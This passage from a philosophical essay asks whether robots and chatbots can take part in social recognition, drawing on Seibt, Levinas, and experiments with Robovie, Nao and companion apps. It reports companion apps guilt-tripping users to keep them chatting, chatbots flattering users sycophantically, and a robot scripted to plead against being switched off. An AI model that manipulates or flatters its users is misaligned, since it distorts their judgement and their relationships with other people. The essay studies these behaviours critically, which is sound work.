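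These laws address a real concern that a company could blame its software and leave the injured with nobody worth suing. To prevent that, they would need to ban only the active incidents, and even that might not be sufficient. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law could allow a limited liability company to run entirely under the control of software. The legal person would then be the company, so a law about AI personhood would not obviously apply.

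The bans also remove the passive incidents, which the concern about liability does not justify. Protecting a system from cruelty would not help its maker avoid a lawsuit, just as protecting dogs does not let their owners escape paying for bites. A legislature may reasonably believe that present systems have no interests to protect. But Ohio's bill would have declared that AI systems cannot feel anything, and a vote cannot change whether they can. If a later system could suffer, it would have less protection under such a law than Happy had in the Bronx, because the cruelty statutes that cover her do not mention software.

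## Whether interaction with machines that simulate recognition is social

While legislatures decide what a robot may not be in law, some people who live with one already greet it, thank it and ask how it feels. Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, thinks this conduct threatens much more than a legal definition, because it challenges a traditional philosophical view of who can take part in social relations. In *Robophilosophy*, she writes that philosophers in the tradition of Descartes treat several capacities as inseparable: self-consciousness, freedom, intentionality (having thoughts about things), the ability to act on norms, and independent judgement about what is true and right. Most of them also hold that only a being with all these capacities can take part in social relations, or, following Hegel, that the capacities and social life depend on each other.

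1. On the traditional view, only a being with the whole package can be a partner in social interaction.
2. Robots lack at least self-consciousness and freedom.
3. People sincerely accept robots as social partners, and some even attribute moral standing to them.
4. Their conduct is therefore evidence against the traditional view.

Seibt thinks this matters a lot because Western democracies justify political authority by appealing to the same combination of capacities. Citizens vote because each supposedly has the last word on what is good for society, and machines that had some of these capacities without the others would make that justification harder to maintain.

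Step 3 depends on experiments, but even if it is true, it does not show that a being can have one capacity in the package without another. People's acceptance of a robot does not give the robot any capacity. A corporation is a better example, if it can answer for breaking a rule without having experiences, and so is Ida, who has experiences but cannot follow a rule. The robots are more relevant to the link between the package and social life.

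### Pretending to treat something as a person

A defender of tradition could reply that people who greet robots are only playing along. Roboticists such as Cynthia Breazeal, who built an expressive robot head called Kismet in the late 1990s, have encouraged this reading. Breazeal hoped people would treat a sociable robot "as if it were a person, and ultimately as a friend". In a chapter of Hakli and Seibt's *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), Seibt argues that nobody can treat a robot as if it were a person.

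Seibt does not object to pretence in general. A child can ride a stick as if it were a horse, and a driver can greet her car, although the car does nothing in return. Sometimes both parties behave as the fiction requires but only one knows it is a fiction, as when a doctor gives a hypochondriac a placebo and treats him as if he were in pain. A small robot that waves back is more like the hypochondriac than the car. But "horse" and "in pain" describe what something is like, and Seibt thinks "person" has a different function.

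1. To treat something as a person is to take on commitments towards it.
2. A commitment is either made or not made, so someone who pretends to make one has simply failed to make it.
3. Whether someone has performed a social act depends on how she behaves, not on her private intentions. A man who says "I promise" with his fingers crossed behind his back has promised.
4. So whoever behaves towards a robot just as one behaves towards a person really has treated it as one, and there is no room for a fictional version of the act.

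Theatre looks like a counterexample, since an actor who promises Juliet that he will come back tomorrow hasn't promised anyone anything. Seibt answers that the commitment is Romeo's, and that the actor has committed himself only to playing Romeo. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with care homes, where nothing marks the interaction as a performance.

The problem is in the last step of Seibt's argument. A promise made with crossed fingers is still a promise if the hearer is someone to whom one can make promises, but Pepper may not be. J. L. Austin, the British philosopher who pioneered the study of such utterances, noticed that they can also misfire, so that a speaker sincerely says the right words but fails to perform the act. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he gives the example of a saint who baptises penguins. The saint is sincere, but the penguins are not baptised. A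 resident who promises Pepper that she will visit on Sunday may be in the same position. Seibt's argument makes it hard to dismiss her words as play, but it does not show that she has made a promise.

### One greeting, taken apart

Seibt herself proposes moving the "as if" from the person to the robot, so that the person really greets the robot and the robot simulates a greeting. She defines simulation as a similarity between two processes, which is closer the more of the original process has a counterpart in the copy. She distinguishes five degrees of simulation, from closest to loosest: functional replication, imitation, mimicking, displaying and approximating. Including real performance, there are six ways to carry out each part of an interaction, and the two parties can carry out their parts in different ways.

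In a talk at Bielefeld University, recorded in the university's *Wie viel Sozialität braucht Künstliche Intelligenz*, Seibt divides a greeting into small acts and grades Kismet on them, purely as an illustration. The last row of the table follows from her general view that robots can so far only simulate an understanding of norms, and is not in her example.

| Part of the greeting | The person | Kismet |
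|---|---|---|
| Recognising who is there | Performs it | Displays it, since it can pick out only certain things |
| Smiling | Performs it | Approximates it |
| Saying hello | Performs it | Mimics it, with a fairly good voice |
| Understanding that a greeting is due | Performs it | Simulates it poorly, if at all |

With only the first three acts, a robot could greet someone in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different ways. Calling all of these "social", or all but one of them "fake", hides a lot of variation. A designer could also use such a table to ask which row matters for a given job. A receptionist robot that picks out visitors well but smiles poorly may be more useful than one with the opposite strengths.

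Seibt (2023) describes a second scale, for the kind of coordination involved, in *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing*. It has ten levels, though she does not insist on that number. The lowest are automatic, as when people in a lift spread out after someone leaves. Higher levels include sharing another's feelings and understanding social norms, and at the top people act as a team with a joint aim. She claims that robots already *realise* some of the lower levels. For example, a delivery robot that slows down to let a nurse pass is actually coordinating its movements with hers, not just acting as if it were.

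Seibt's concept of "sociomorphing", perceiving the social capacities that a non-human partner actually has, is a real improvement on the idea that people project human minds onto machines. *Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw 2022) repeats an example from Seibt and her colleagues, that one can undress in front of a dog without shame. Someone who does so is treating the dog as neither a small human being nor furniture. A nurse who steps aside for the delivery robot may be doing something similar. But the resident who asked Pepper whether it was happy too was not perceiving a capacity that Pepper had.

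Seibt's claim that being social is a matter of degree also fits awkwardly with her argument against pretence, which relies on commitments being all or nothing. If they are, a robot that simulates a promise extremely well has still made no promise, and her scale measures only how much its behaviour resembles promising. She could accept this by saying that robots take part in some forms of social interaction but not in those that need commitments from both sides. That position would be sensible, but it would leave the traditional view unchallenged for promises, friendship and most of what philosophers of recognition care about.

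Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer, who study how people use language, argue instead that we understand robots as *depictions* of social agents, as we understand puppets or statues, and don't take them for social agents even in a limited way. Seibt accepts this for Kismet's smile, which takes some effort to read as a smile. She finds it less plausible for more lifelike robots such as Sophia and Ameca, because people may see their smiles as insincere rather than as pictures of smiles. She also points out that robot movements trigger many of the same automatic responses as human movements, before anyone has time to interpret them.

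The automatic responses show less than she suggests, because a cinema audience also flinches when a lion leaps at the camera. The insincere smile is also odd evidence for her view, because a smile can be insincere only if the one smiling could have meant it. Anyone who sees Sophia's smile as insincere therefore credits Sophia with a capacity for sincerity that it lacks.

Seibt remarks that a three-dimensional pipe made of imitation wood is still a pipe, with restricted functionality. Similarly, a good enough copy of a chair is something to sit on, but a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery. Much of the dispute about social robots is over whether simulated recognition counts as recognition if it is good enough, or remains counterfeit however good it is.

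### Noticing, confirming and taking turns

Brinck and Balkenius in effect treat recognition as something robots can achieve through bodily, observable behaviour, and they want to build robots that do this. Suppose a robot and a hospital porter called Sam have to carry a table down a corridor. The robot first *identifies* Sam by predicting what he is about to do, not just by matching his face to a name. It bases the prediction on his gaze, posture and movement, and on what it has stored from earlier jobs. It then *confirms* the identification, perhaps by saying hello or just shifting its end of the table, so that Sam can tell it has taken him into account. After that they *take turns*, with one leading through the doorway and the other following. Recognition becomes mutual once each shows that the other can influence what it does.

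A scripted greeting fails this test. If a timer or a face detector triggers a robot's hello, and nothing the robot does later depends on how the person responds, the greeting serves no joint purpose. Brinck and Balkenius mention robots that kept taking turns without registering that the human had stopped responding. In 2018 they knew of no robot that fully met their requirements, but they thought all the necessary behaviour was within reach.

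They knowingly leave out Brandom's commitments and entitlements, Honneth's respect, and the idea that people value mutual recognition for its own sake, because all of these seem to them too much to ask of a robot. They use functional equality instead, which holds between two parties for one task in one setting, as it does between Sam and the robot with respect to the table.

But a slave and his master can also carry a table together. Each watches the other's feet and slows down when the other does, and they may take turns leading. They are functional equals until they put the table down. The three stages leave out what the master denies the slave, so they do not describe the recognition that slaves have fought for. The account is also too narrow. A paralysed patient cannot shift her posture or take a turn, and Nora may never look back at anyone on cue, yet a good nurse recognises both of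 them.

The paper's ethical argument has a related tension. Brinck and Balkenius criticise cute, emotional robots for humiliating their users. They use Honneth's full theory to explain the harm, arguing that such robots offer an emotional relationship without having any feelings and deny users equal standing. Their own robot would not give users equal standing either, but it would not appear to offer it. This is sound design advice when somebody wants help with a table, but it does less for a lonely resident who complains that nobody regards her as anyone in particular.

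### Answering a face

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, think discussions of what we owe a being usually start in the wrong place. The usual approach is to settle which properties matter, such as consciousness, check whether the being has them, and then decide how to treat it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that philosophers have never agreed on the list of properties, and that nobody can look inside another being to check for them. They propose reversing the order, so that people first meet something and respond to it, and its moral standing grows out of that relation. In their joint article *Facing Animals* (2014), they ask under what conditions an entity becomes a moral subject, and look for the answer in language, personal relations and the places where people and animals live. On this view, a pig that has a name and sleeps in the kitchen has a moral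 standing that a numbered pig in a shed lacks.

Gunkel in particular takes this from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher for whom ethics begins when another's face makes a claim on me, before I have worked out who or what the other is. For Levinas, the claim does not depend on any return. I am responsible for the other, he told an interviewer, and "reciprocity is *his* affair". His theory accommodates Ida and Nora more easily than any other theory of social life in this dispute, because it applies whether or not they will ever answer.

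It is less clear that Levinas would have welcomed robots. In an essay about his years as a prisoner of war in Germany, he describes how guards and passers-by looked at the Jewish prisoners as though they were not human. For a few weeks a stray dog the prisoners named Bobby lived near the camp and barked joyfully when they came back from work. Levinas writes that Bobby had no doubt that they were men, and calls him the last Kantian in Nazi Germany, although he lacked the brain for universal maxims. The story is good evidence that a greeting can matter a great deal to people even if the greeter has no concept of a person. But when Levinas was later asked whether animals have faces in his sense, he hesitated and said he did not know whether a snake has one.

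For Levinas, the other's face disturbs me because I did not make it and it does not fit my plans. But designers choose a companion robot's face, often after testing several, to get the response they want. If its big eyes move a resident to protect it, she may be answering the design team rather than the robot.

The Norwegian scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra raises three objections to the relational approach in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021). First, its proponents claim to leave human self-centredness behind, but the approach makes a robot's standing depend on how human beings happen to relate to it. Second, it indirectly reintroduces properties as a basis for standing, because people relate to a robot according to its voice, movements and looks. Third, it has absurd implications in extreme cases. One could imagine a plastic seal that everyone in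 a building adores, which would seem to have a higher standing than an unpopular resident whom nobody visits.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would surely say that the residents ought to visit her. But this obligation cannot come from a relation with her, since they have none. It has to come from something about her, such as her loneliness, or from a relation they *should* have, in which case someone has to explain why they should have it with her and not with the seal. Seibt objects that a theory based on how each person regards the robot leaves no way to produce descriptions that different people can check. A government needs such descriptions to decide whether to allow robots in nursing homes.

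Even if the relational approach worked, it would show only that people may owe a robot some regard, which is no help to a resident who wants to matter to someone.

### Keeping the demanding concept

Philosophers who resist Seibt's conclusion can accept that people are fond of robots, but they deny that this fondness changes what the robot contributes. Raul Hakli, her co-editor, set out in 2014 what the usual philosophical accounts require for social interaction. Seibt credits him with showing that one cannot simply relax these requirements, because too many other ideas depend on them. If Pepper is a social partner in the ordinary sense, then it makes sense to ask whether one has let Pepper down, whether Pepper lied about being pleased, and whether it is rude to leave while Pepper is talking. Someone who calls Pepper a partner but dismisses all these questions is using the word in a different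 sense.

According to Hakli and Seibt's summary, two other contributors to the volume, Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken, make the demand precise by distinguishing three stages of social behaviour. At the first stage, chimpanzees keep to certain patterns in how they treat infants because dominant members of the group enforce them. At the second, three-year-olds follow rules because others expect it, as they show by protesting when somebody breaks the rules of a game. At the third, an agent follows a rule because it understands that the rule holds in every case of its kind. Brandl and Esken reserve full social agency for this third stage and think robots are unlikely to reach it.

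That standard excludes robots, but it also excludes the three-year-old. A girl who shouts "you have to wait your turn!" at her cousin is interacting socially, whatever she understands about rules in general, so it is better to change a definition of social agency that excludes her.

Mark Bickhard offers a more promising criterion in the same book. He thinks a social agent must have a stake in the world that gives it a reason to maintain its relations with others. Living things have such a stake because they must keep themselves going to survive. A flame or an animal exists only as long as it takes in fuel, and Bickhard thinks the difference between going well and going wrong first arises in nature from this dependence. Present robots have no comparable stake, so they only simulate being social. He allows that engineers might one day build a robot with the right kind of organisation, and that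 it would actually be social.

On this view, Ida takes part in social life from her first day and Pepper does not, which matches what most people would say. The view also explains why even sympathetic writers find interaction with robots one-sided. Zebrowski and McGraw hope to use Seibt's ideas to build more general artificial minds. One of them has a dog that steals things in order to be chased, and the game continues because she and the dog frustrate each other's plans. They concede that with current robots, by contrast, people supply most of the meaning. Some will find Bickhard's view too biological, since it is not obvious why having something to lose must involve anything like metabolism. But asking what a machine has at stake seems better than asking whether it grasps rules as rules, since a language model can at least talk very fluently about that.

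### What sincere treatment is evidence of

Suppose a woman called Margit has sincerely greeted the robot in her care home every morning for a year. One can conclude that philosophers have the wrong concept of the social, that the concept is changing, or that Margit is mistaken.

The argument that we have the wrong concept of social interaction is best made without robots. A father plays peekaboo with a baby who has no idea of norms and could not say what a person is. Nobody disputes that this is social interaction, so a definition that requires both parties to have all the capacities Seibt lists must be wrong. Seibt is right about this, and right that partners can have very unequal capacities. But the baby delights in her father's face, and things can go badly for her if he stops coming, so the example doesn't show whether a partner can lack a mind or a stake altogether. Margit's sincerity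 doesn't help settle that question either.

Concepts also change without anyone having been wrong. "Computer" used to be a job title. Chess was once a game for two people, but now nobody corrects someone who says she played against her phone. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. If enough people come to say that they "had company" when only a robot was there, they will be right in the new sense of the phrase.

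Such a change would involve a loss. People now complain that a brother who rings every Sunday and says everything a brother should, but never listens, is only going through the motions. That complaint would make no sense if company consisted only in going through the motions. In the talk at Bielefeld, Seibt quotes the psychologist Sherry Turkle's worry that the performance of connection comes to seem connection enough. *Robot Rulez!?* warns of a similar loss in the practice of greeting, though its concern is a shrinking repertoire rather than a lower standard. A change of this kind is possible, but it would not be a discovery about what company was all along.

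The third answer is that Margit is mistaken. *Social Robots and Society* records a disagreement over whether treating robots as human is an error that invites deception or can be appropriate. The best argument for calling it an error is that people can be sincere about something false. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote in good faith has not widened the concept of money. Similarly, a widower may write sincere letters for months to a woman he met online, then learn that a gang has been answering with stock phrases. He says that she never existed, rather than concluding that romance is possible without a second person, which shows that he had been using the demanding concept from the start.

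Whether this describes Margit depends on what she believes. If she thinks the robot is glad to see her, she is like the widower. But she may know roughly how it works and say good morning anyway, because she likes the ritual and the robot's pleasant reply. In that case she has no false belief to correct. Her greeting may still misfire, as the saint's baptism did, but she can know that and not mind.

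Margit's sincerity is good evidence only about her own half of the exchange. Seibt's own theory supports this. She holds that a full description of a social interaction needs seven perspectives, three for each party (its view of what it is doing, of how the other will understand this, and of how it looks by the norms they share) and one for an outside observer. Three of the seven are the robot's. Margit cannot supply those by being sincere, just as the widower could not write the woman's letters for her. So it seems fair to say that her mornings are social in that she and the robot really coordinate, turn by turn, but that nothing in them amounts to the robot's recognising her.

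Suppose the company replaces the robot overnight and copies its files across, so that the new one greets Margit by name and remembers her jokes. She might not mind, or she might feel that a friend has gone and that the staff should have told her. If she does feel that way, telling her that the concept of a friend has recently become less strict would do little to comfort her.

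## How people treat artificial partners, and what they get in return

Many people suffered a loss like Margit's in August 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model and withdrew GPT-4o, the one they had been talking to in ChatGPT. Some wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. The users' grief was sincere, but it is unclear whether they thought OpenAI had wronged GPT-4o or only taken something from them. Experiments on how people treat artificial partners can sometimes distinguish between these two views.

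### A robot in a closet

The best-known of these experiments is Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), in which 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent a quarter of an hour with a humanoid robot. Robovie showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of them gave. Then an adult interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that it had not had enough chances to guess and that it was scared of the dark. The adult said it was just a robot and put it in anyway. A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone had been controlling it.

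The researchers then interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

| What the child said | Share of children |
|---|---|
| It was unfair to Robovie to stop its turn | 88% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 77% |
| Robovie has feelings | 60% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 54% |
| Robovie should be paid if it teaches all day | 42% |
| Robovie should have a vote | 33% |
| A person may not own Robovie | 14% |
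| A person may not sell Robovie | 11% |

Almost all the children said it would be wrong to shut a person in the closet, and none objected to putting a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also used a stricter test, which counted a child as making a moral judgement only if the child called the act wrong, said it would be wrong even in a country where everyone did it, and gave a reason about fairness or welfare. By this test, 31% made a moral judgement about Robovie and 74% about a person.

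The children's answers on fairness and on ownership are hard to reconcile if standing is a single thing. Thompson's point that some duties hold only under the rules of a game may explain part of the difference, since a child can think that a player is owed its turn but is owed nothing after the game ends. But many of the children who objected to putting Robovie in the closet mentioned its feelings, which matter outside the game too.

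The low figures on ownership are also hard to interpret. When the researchers asked the children to imagine that aliens had come to an Earth with robots but no people, 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie. The robot and the sale were the same as before, so the children may have been thinking about who is entitled to own a robot rather than what a robot is owed, or they may have disliked the aliens.

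Some of the children's behavior was politeness. Robovie complimented each child on her orange shoes when her shoes were another color, and 58% of the children let the mistake pass. More than a third of these said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. When the adult led Robovie away, hardly any child said anything. That may show only that children don't like to contradict adults, but it means they said what they did about the closet afterwards without having to give anything up.

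The children seem to have meant what they said. They kept to their answers when the interviewers challenged them. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study by Rachel Severson in which children admitted that they had to pretend a stuffed dog had feelings but denied pretending about a robot dinosaur. In Kahn and colleagues' own study, the 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, and only 37% of them objected to putting the robot in the closet. That study included no adults.

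A later survey did ask adults, though about AI in general. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report that in 2023 about one American adult in five believed some AI system was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. People can support rights for sentient AI while thinking that no present system is sentient, so the 38% is weak evidence of how people regard the chatbot they use.

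### Switching off a robot that objects

Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a 2007 study by Christoph Bartneck in which a talking, cat-like robot begged for its life while a scientist insisted that the adult participant switch it off. Every participant eventually did.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a small robot called Nao. A voice from a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao cried out to 43 of them that it was scared and asked them not to. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the other 42.

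Nao's objection made a difference, though 30 of the 43 people overrode it. Among those who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong. People who pity Nao treat it as a creature that can suffer. Deferring to its will is closer to respect, because it treats Nao's refusal as a reason in itself, but few people gave this reason.

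Hesitation is weaker evidence. People who heard the plea waited about ten seconds before switching Nao off, while the others waited under five. But the delay seems to reflect surprise more than regard, because they waited longest when Nao had earlier been cold and businesslike, and how much they liked the robot made no difference.

It is also unclear what people believe when they say that Nao does not want something. According to Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, they may think the robot really has the wish, treat the wish as part of a story, or have no view on the matter. Datteri notes that few experiments set out to ask which.

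Companion chatbots now make similar pleas to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered about two in five with a guilt trip, a teasing hint or something similar. In the team's experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation, but mostly by making them curious or annoyed. This suggests that someone who stays after a chatbot objects may not be doing so out of consideration for it.

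In a survey of AI users by the publisher Future, about two thirds of the Americans said they were polite to AI. Most of them thought it was the nice thing to do, and a minority wanted to be safe in case machines ever took over. Neither reason requires believing that rudeness would wrong a chatbot.

### Trusting machines and exploiting them

Economic games test how people act when kindness costs them money. In Karpus and his colleagues' version of the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Participants play for real money and only once, so nobody has a reputation to protect.

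Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people play games of this sort with a human or an AI agent. They ran nine experiments with five kinds of game, according to the NOMIS Foundation. Participants expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they exploited it more often than they exploited people. They did so only when they benefited, which suggests that they were not simply hostile to machines. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting the AI.

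The players believed that the AI would do its part, but many still felt they owed it nothing. Their conduct does not fit the idea that we owe cooperation to whoever returns it. Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that once people realise a robot will cooperate no matter what, they will use it for their own ends. She worries that nobody will let self-driving cars into traffic.

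The players may also have been right not to feel guilty. When the second player takes 100 points instead of 70, they gain 30 and the first player loses 70, but the loss doesn't matter to a machine that has no use for money. On this explanation, people accept an obligation not to leave their partner with nothing, but think it applies only to partners who can be made worse off.

A later study with a language model suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (2025), Dvorak and colleagues had some 3,500 people play games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decisions for another person, who still received the winnings. Participants were less fair and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, even though a person would bear the loss. Their behavior did not get worse when they were unsure whether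 the person or ChatGPT was deciding. People may feel less obligation to someone when a machine decides on that person's behalf.

People's treatment of artificial partners also differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents and people at the same rate, and reported similar feelings about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit AI agents as the Americans did, though perhaps less.

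The comparison shows that a clear conscience about exploiting machines is not a fixed human response. Buddhist or animist ideas that objects can have souls may not explain the difference between countries, because Karpus and colleagues mention a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea saw robots less positively than people in Western countries did. The Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so they might respond differently now.

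### Soldiers who rescue their robots

Many players in these games took advantage of machines for small sums, but some soldiers have risked their lives for one. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq named their robots and sometimes held funerals for them. In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer describes a soldier who ran out under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot.

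The philosopher Nolen Gertz explains such conduct with Honneth's idea of solidarity, the esteem people have for one another's work. According to Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, Gertz argues that soldiers see themselves in the robot because it does a soldier's job. They also see that when something doing their job breaks, the army replaces it. Gertz concludes that their solidarity is the basis of a demand that members of the military, human or robotic, be respected instead of replaced. On this reading, soldiers' rescue of the robot reflects how they want others to see them more than what they think the robot is.

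Juchniewicz objects that a cash machine does a bank clerk's job, yet nobody would risk their life for one. She thinks the soldiers respond to the robot's vulnerability and resistance, meaning that it can be destroyed, but only by violence. This is also true of a cash machine, so her explanation faces the same counterexample. The obvious difference is that the robot goes into danger in the soldiers' place, day after day, and they may be alive because of it.

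Gratitude for that would be understandable, though on Ikäheimo's account we owe real gratitude only to someone who helped us freely and for our sake. Soldiers also have more ordinary reasons to recover a robot: it is expensive, and without it a person may have to approach the next bomb. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 bomb-disposal specialists for her doctoral research. They called the robot a tool but were also sad to lose it, and they told her that such feelings did not affect their decisions in the field. So rescues of this kind may be rare, and we cannot know from a single story whether the soldier ran to save a comrade or to recover equipment.

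### Whether cruelty to machines damages character

Kant thought that a man who shoots his faithful dog harms his own capacity for sympathy. In *Sympathy for Dolores* (2020), Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald make a similar argument about robots. They deny that current robots have dignity or rights, but argue that people respond to social robots with sympathy, much as they do to one another, and so can practise virtues and vices on them. Someone who enjoys tormenting a screaming robot is suppressing the sympathy he needs to treat people well, so he has a reason to treat the robot decently even if it feels nothing.

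The argument depends on people carrying this conduct over to other people, and there is little evidence that they do. Kahn and colleagues worry that a child who can order a robot friend to fetch water and play whatever he likes will learn the habits of a master and miss the quarrels through which children learn fairness. They cite research on violent television and video games as evidence of such effects, but that research is contested. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) studied about a thousand British teenagers, using an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found no link between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour.

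Researchers have learned more about why people abuse robots than about what effects the abuse has. Nomura and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had blocked, kicked or insulted a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Most saw the robot as humanlike, and the children said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. This is evidence against the hope that lifelike robots will automatically bring out kindness. It also fits the first part of Cappuccio's argument, since these children were not treating the robot as a mere tool, like a broom. But nobody has shown that such children later treat their classmates worse, and if some did, they might have been unkind to begin with.

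The argument from character also concerns only harm to people. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* (2026) argues instead that we could wrong an artificial carer by making it befriend us, even if it deceived nobody and its users had no bad attitude. This argument requires a carer that can be wronged, so it does not apply to Nao. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a small precaution in case the models have a welfare of their own.

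### Love from a companion that is always there

What people get from artificial partners depends on which kind of recognition they want. As Juchniewicz summarises Honneth's three forms of recognition, love supports self-confidence, respect for someone as a bearer of equal rights supports self-respect, and esteem for her abilities and contributions supports self-esteem. A system that recognises no one cannot give love, respect or esteem in the full sense, but it might still produce some of their effects.

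If love is caring about someone's good for its own sake, a chatbot without concern for anyone cannot love its user, though it can respond patiently, remember past conversations and provide company at any hour. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in the spring of 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. About a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to their friends.

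Experiments on loneliness have had mixed results. De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that feeling heard explained much of the effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant difference between the two groups' social lives.

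In the largest of these trials, Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use and not the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Together these studies support the claim that a conversation with a chatbot can bring short-term relief. They do not establish that using one makes people less lonely over months, or that it makes the average user lonelier.

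People also value a kind message less if they think a machine wrote it, even when the wording is the same. In nine experiments with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people sympathetic replies written by AI and told some of them that a human had written the replies. Participants found the replies more supportive when they thought the writer was human. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, the kinds closest to love.

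Love is also directed at a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that we seem to embrace the whole changing personality of those we love, and could not simply replace them with others who have similar characteristics. Some users of GPT-4o felt this way about the model and did not want its more capable successor. But GPT-4o was about as warm to millions of other people, and would not have missed any of them.

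### Respect without anyone to answer to

Respect is easier for a machine to deliver, at least in part, because much of it lies in how a person is treated. A hospital's chatbot that asks a patient before sharing her records, and doesn't share them if she refuses, gives her what she has a right to. The hospital owes her this respect and can use software to show it.

The hospital can also fail to show it through software. Juchniewicz draws on the philosopher Rosalie Waelen, who argues that facial-recognition systems can misrecognise people. A traveller may feel insulted if a border gate repeatedly fails to detect her face while others walk through. She can reasonably resent an agency that bought the gate without checking whether it worked for people like her, though resenting the gate itself would make little sense.

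Engineers can also make a system behave more respectfully towards the person it serves. In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) instructed an AI tutor to treat the learner as an autonomous subject, an idea from Hegel. The quality of its tutoring rose by 1.34 to 1.92 standard deviations, a very large effect, but language models also played the learners and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can produce a respectful style, but it did not test how that style affects real students.

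Holding someone to account is the part of respect that is hard to simulate. A co-authority, in Ikäheimo's sense, shares norms with others and has to answer for breaking them. A friend who says "you were unfair to her" treats you as a co-authority. Someone who agrees with everything you say treats you as someone to keep happy, which is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude.

Many chatbots flatter their users. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than humans did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received responses from a flattering model became surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model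 more. These findings are better evidence that artificial partners can affect how we treat other people than anything yet known about cruelty to robots. However, the experiments measured intentions shortly afterwards, not lasting character.

### Praise that could not have been withheld

Flattery also undermines the third form of recognition. The argument is that praise is worth little if the giver could not have withheld it, as with the honour that Hegel's lord extracted from his bondsman. Part of the argument concerns evidence, since praise given regardless of merit does not show merit.

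Suppose Dev has written a short story and thinks it has an even chance of being good. His friend Asha praises 80% of the good stories she reads and 20% of the bad ones. If she praises his, the odds that it is good rise from 1:1 to 0.8:0.2, or 4:1. A compliant chatbot praises 95% of good stories and 95% of bad ones. Its praise multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so Dev learns nothing about whether his story is good.

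Developers could fix this defect by training a chatbot to praise good stories and criticise bad ones, and its verdict might then be more informative than Asha's. But a verdict can be informative without expressing esteem. A chess program can report that 95% of a player's moves were accurate, and it would have given her a low score if she had played badly. The score gives her a good reason to think well of her play, even though the program doesn't think well of her.

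So "it could not have been refused" combines two complaints. One is that the praise does not depend on merit, which better training can fix. The other is that the praise does not express anyone's conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that esteeming something without accurate knowledge, or against one's own convictions, is arguably not real esteem and is even insulting. A compliant chatbot may have read all of Dev's story, but it is at least doubtful that the chatbot has any conviction about it.

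Waelen defends the value of feeling recognised. She argues that, on the wide concept of recognition, what matters is a technology's effect on someone's self-development, whether or not he considers it able to recognise him. This is plausible when the feeling helps someone do something. If empty encouragement gives Dev the confidence to send his story to a magazine, it has done him good, and any esteem he later gets from readers will be real. The feeling is also pleasant, which is worth something to a person who has few pleasant feelings.

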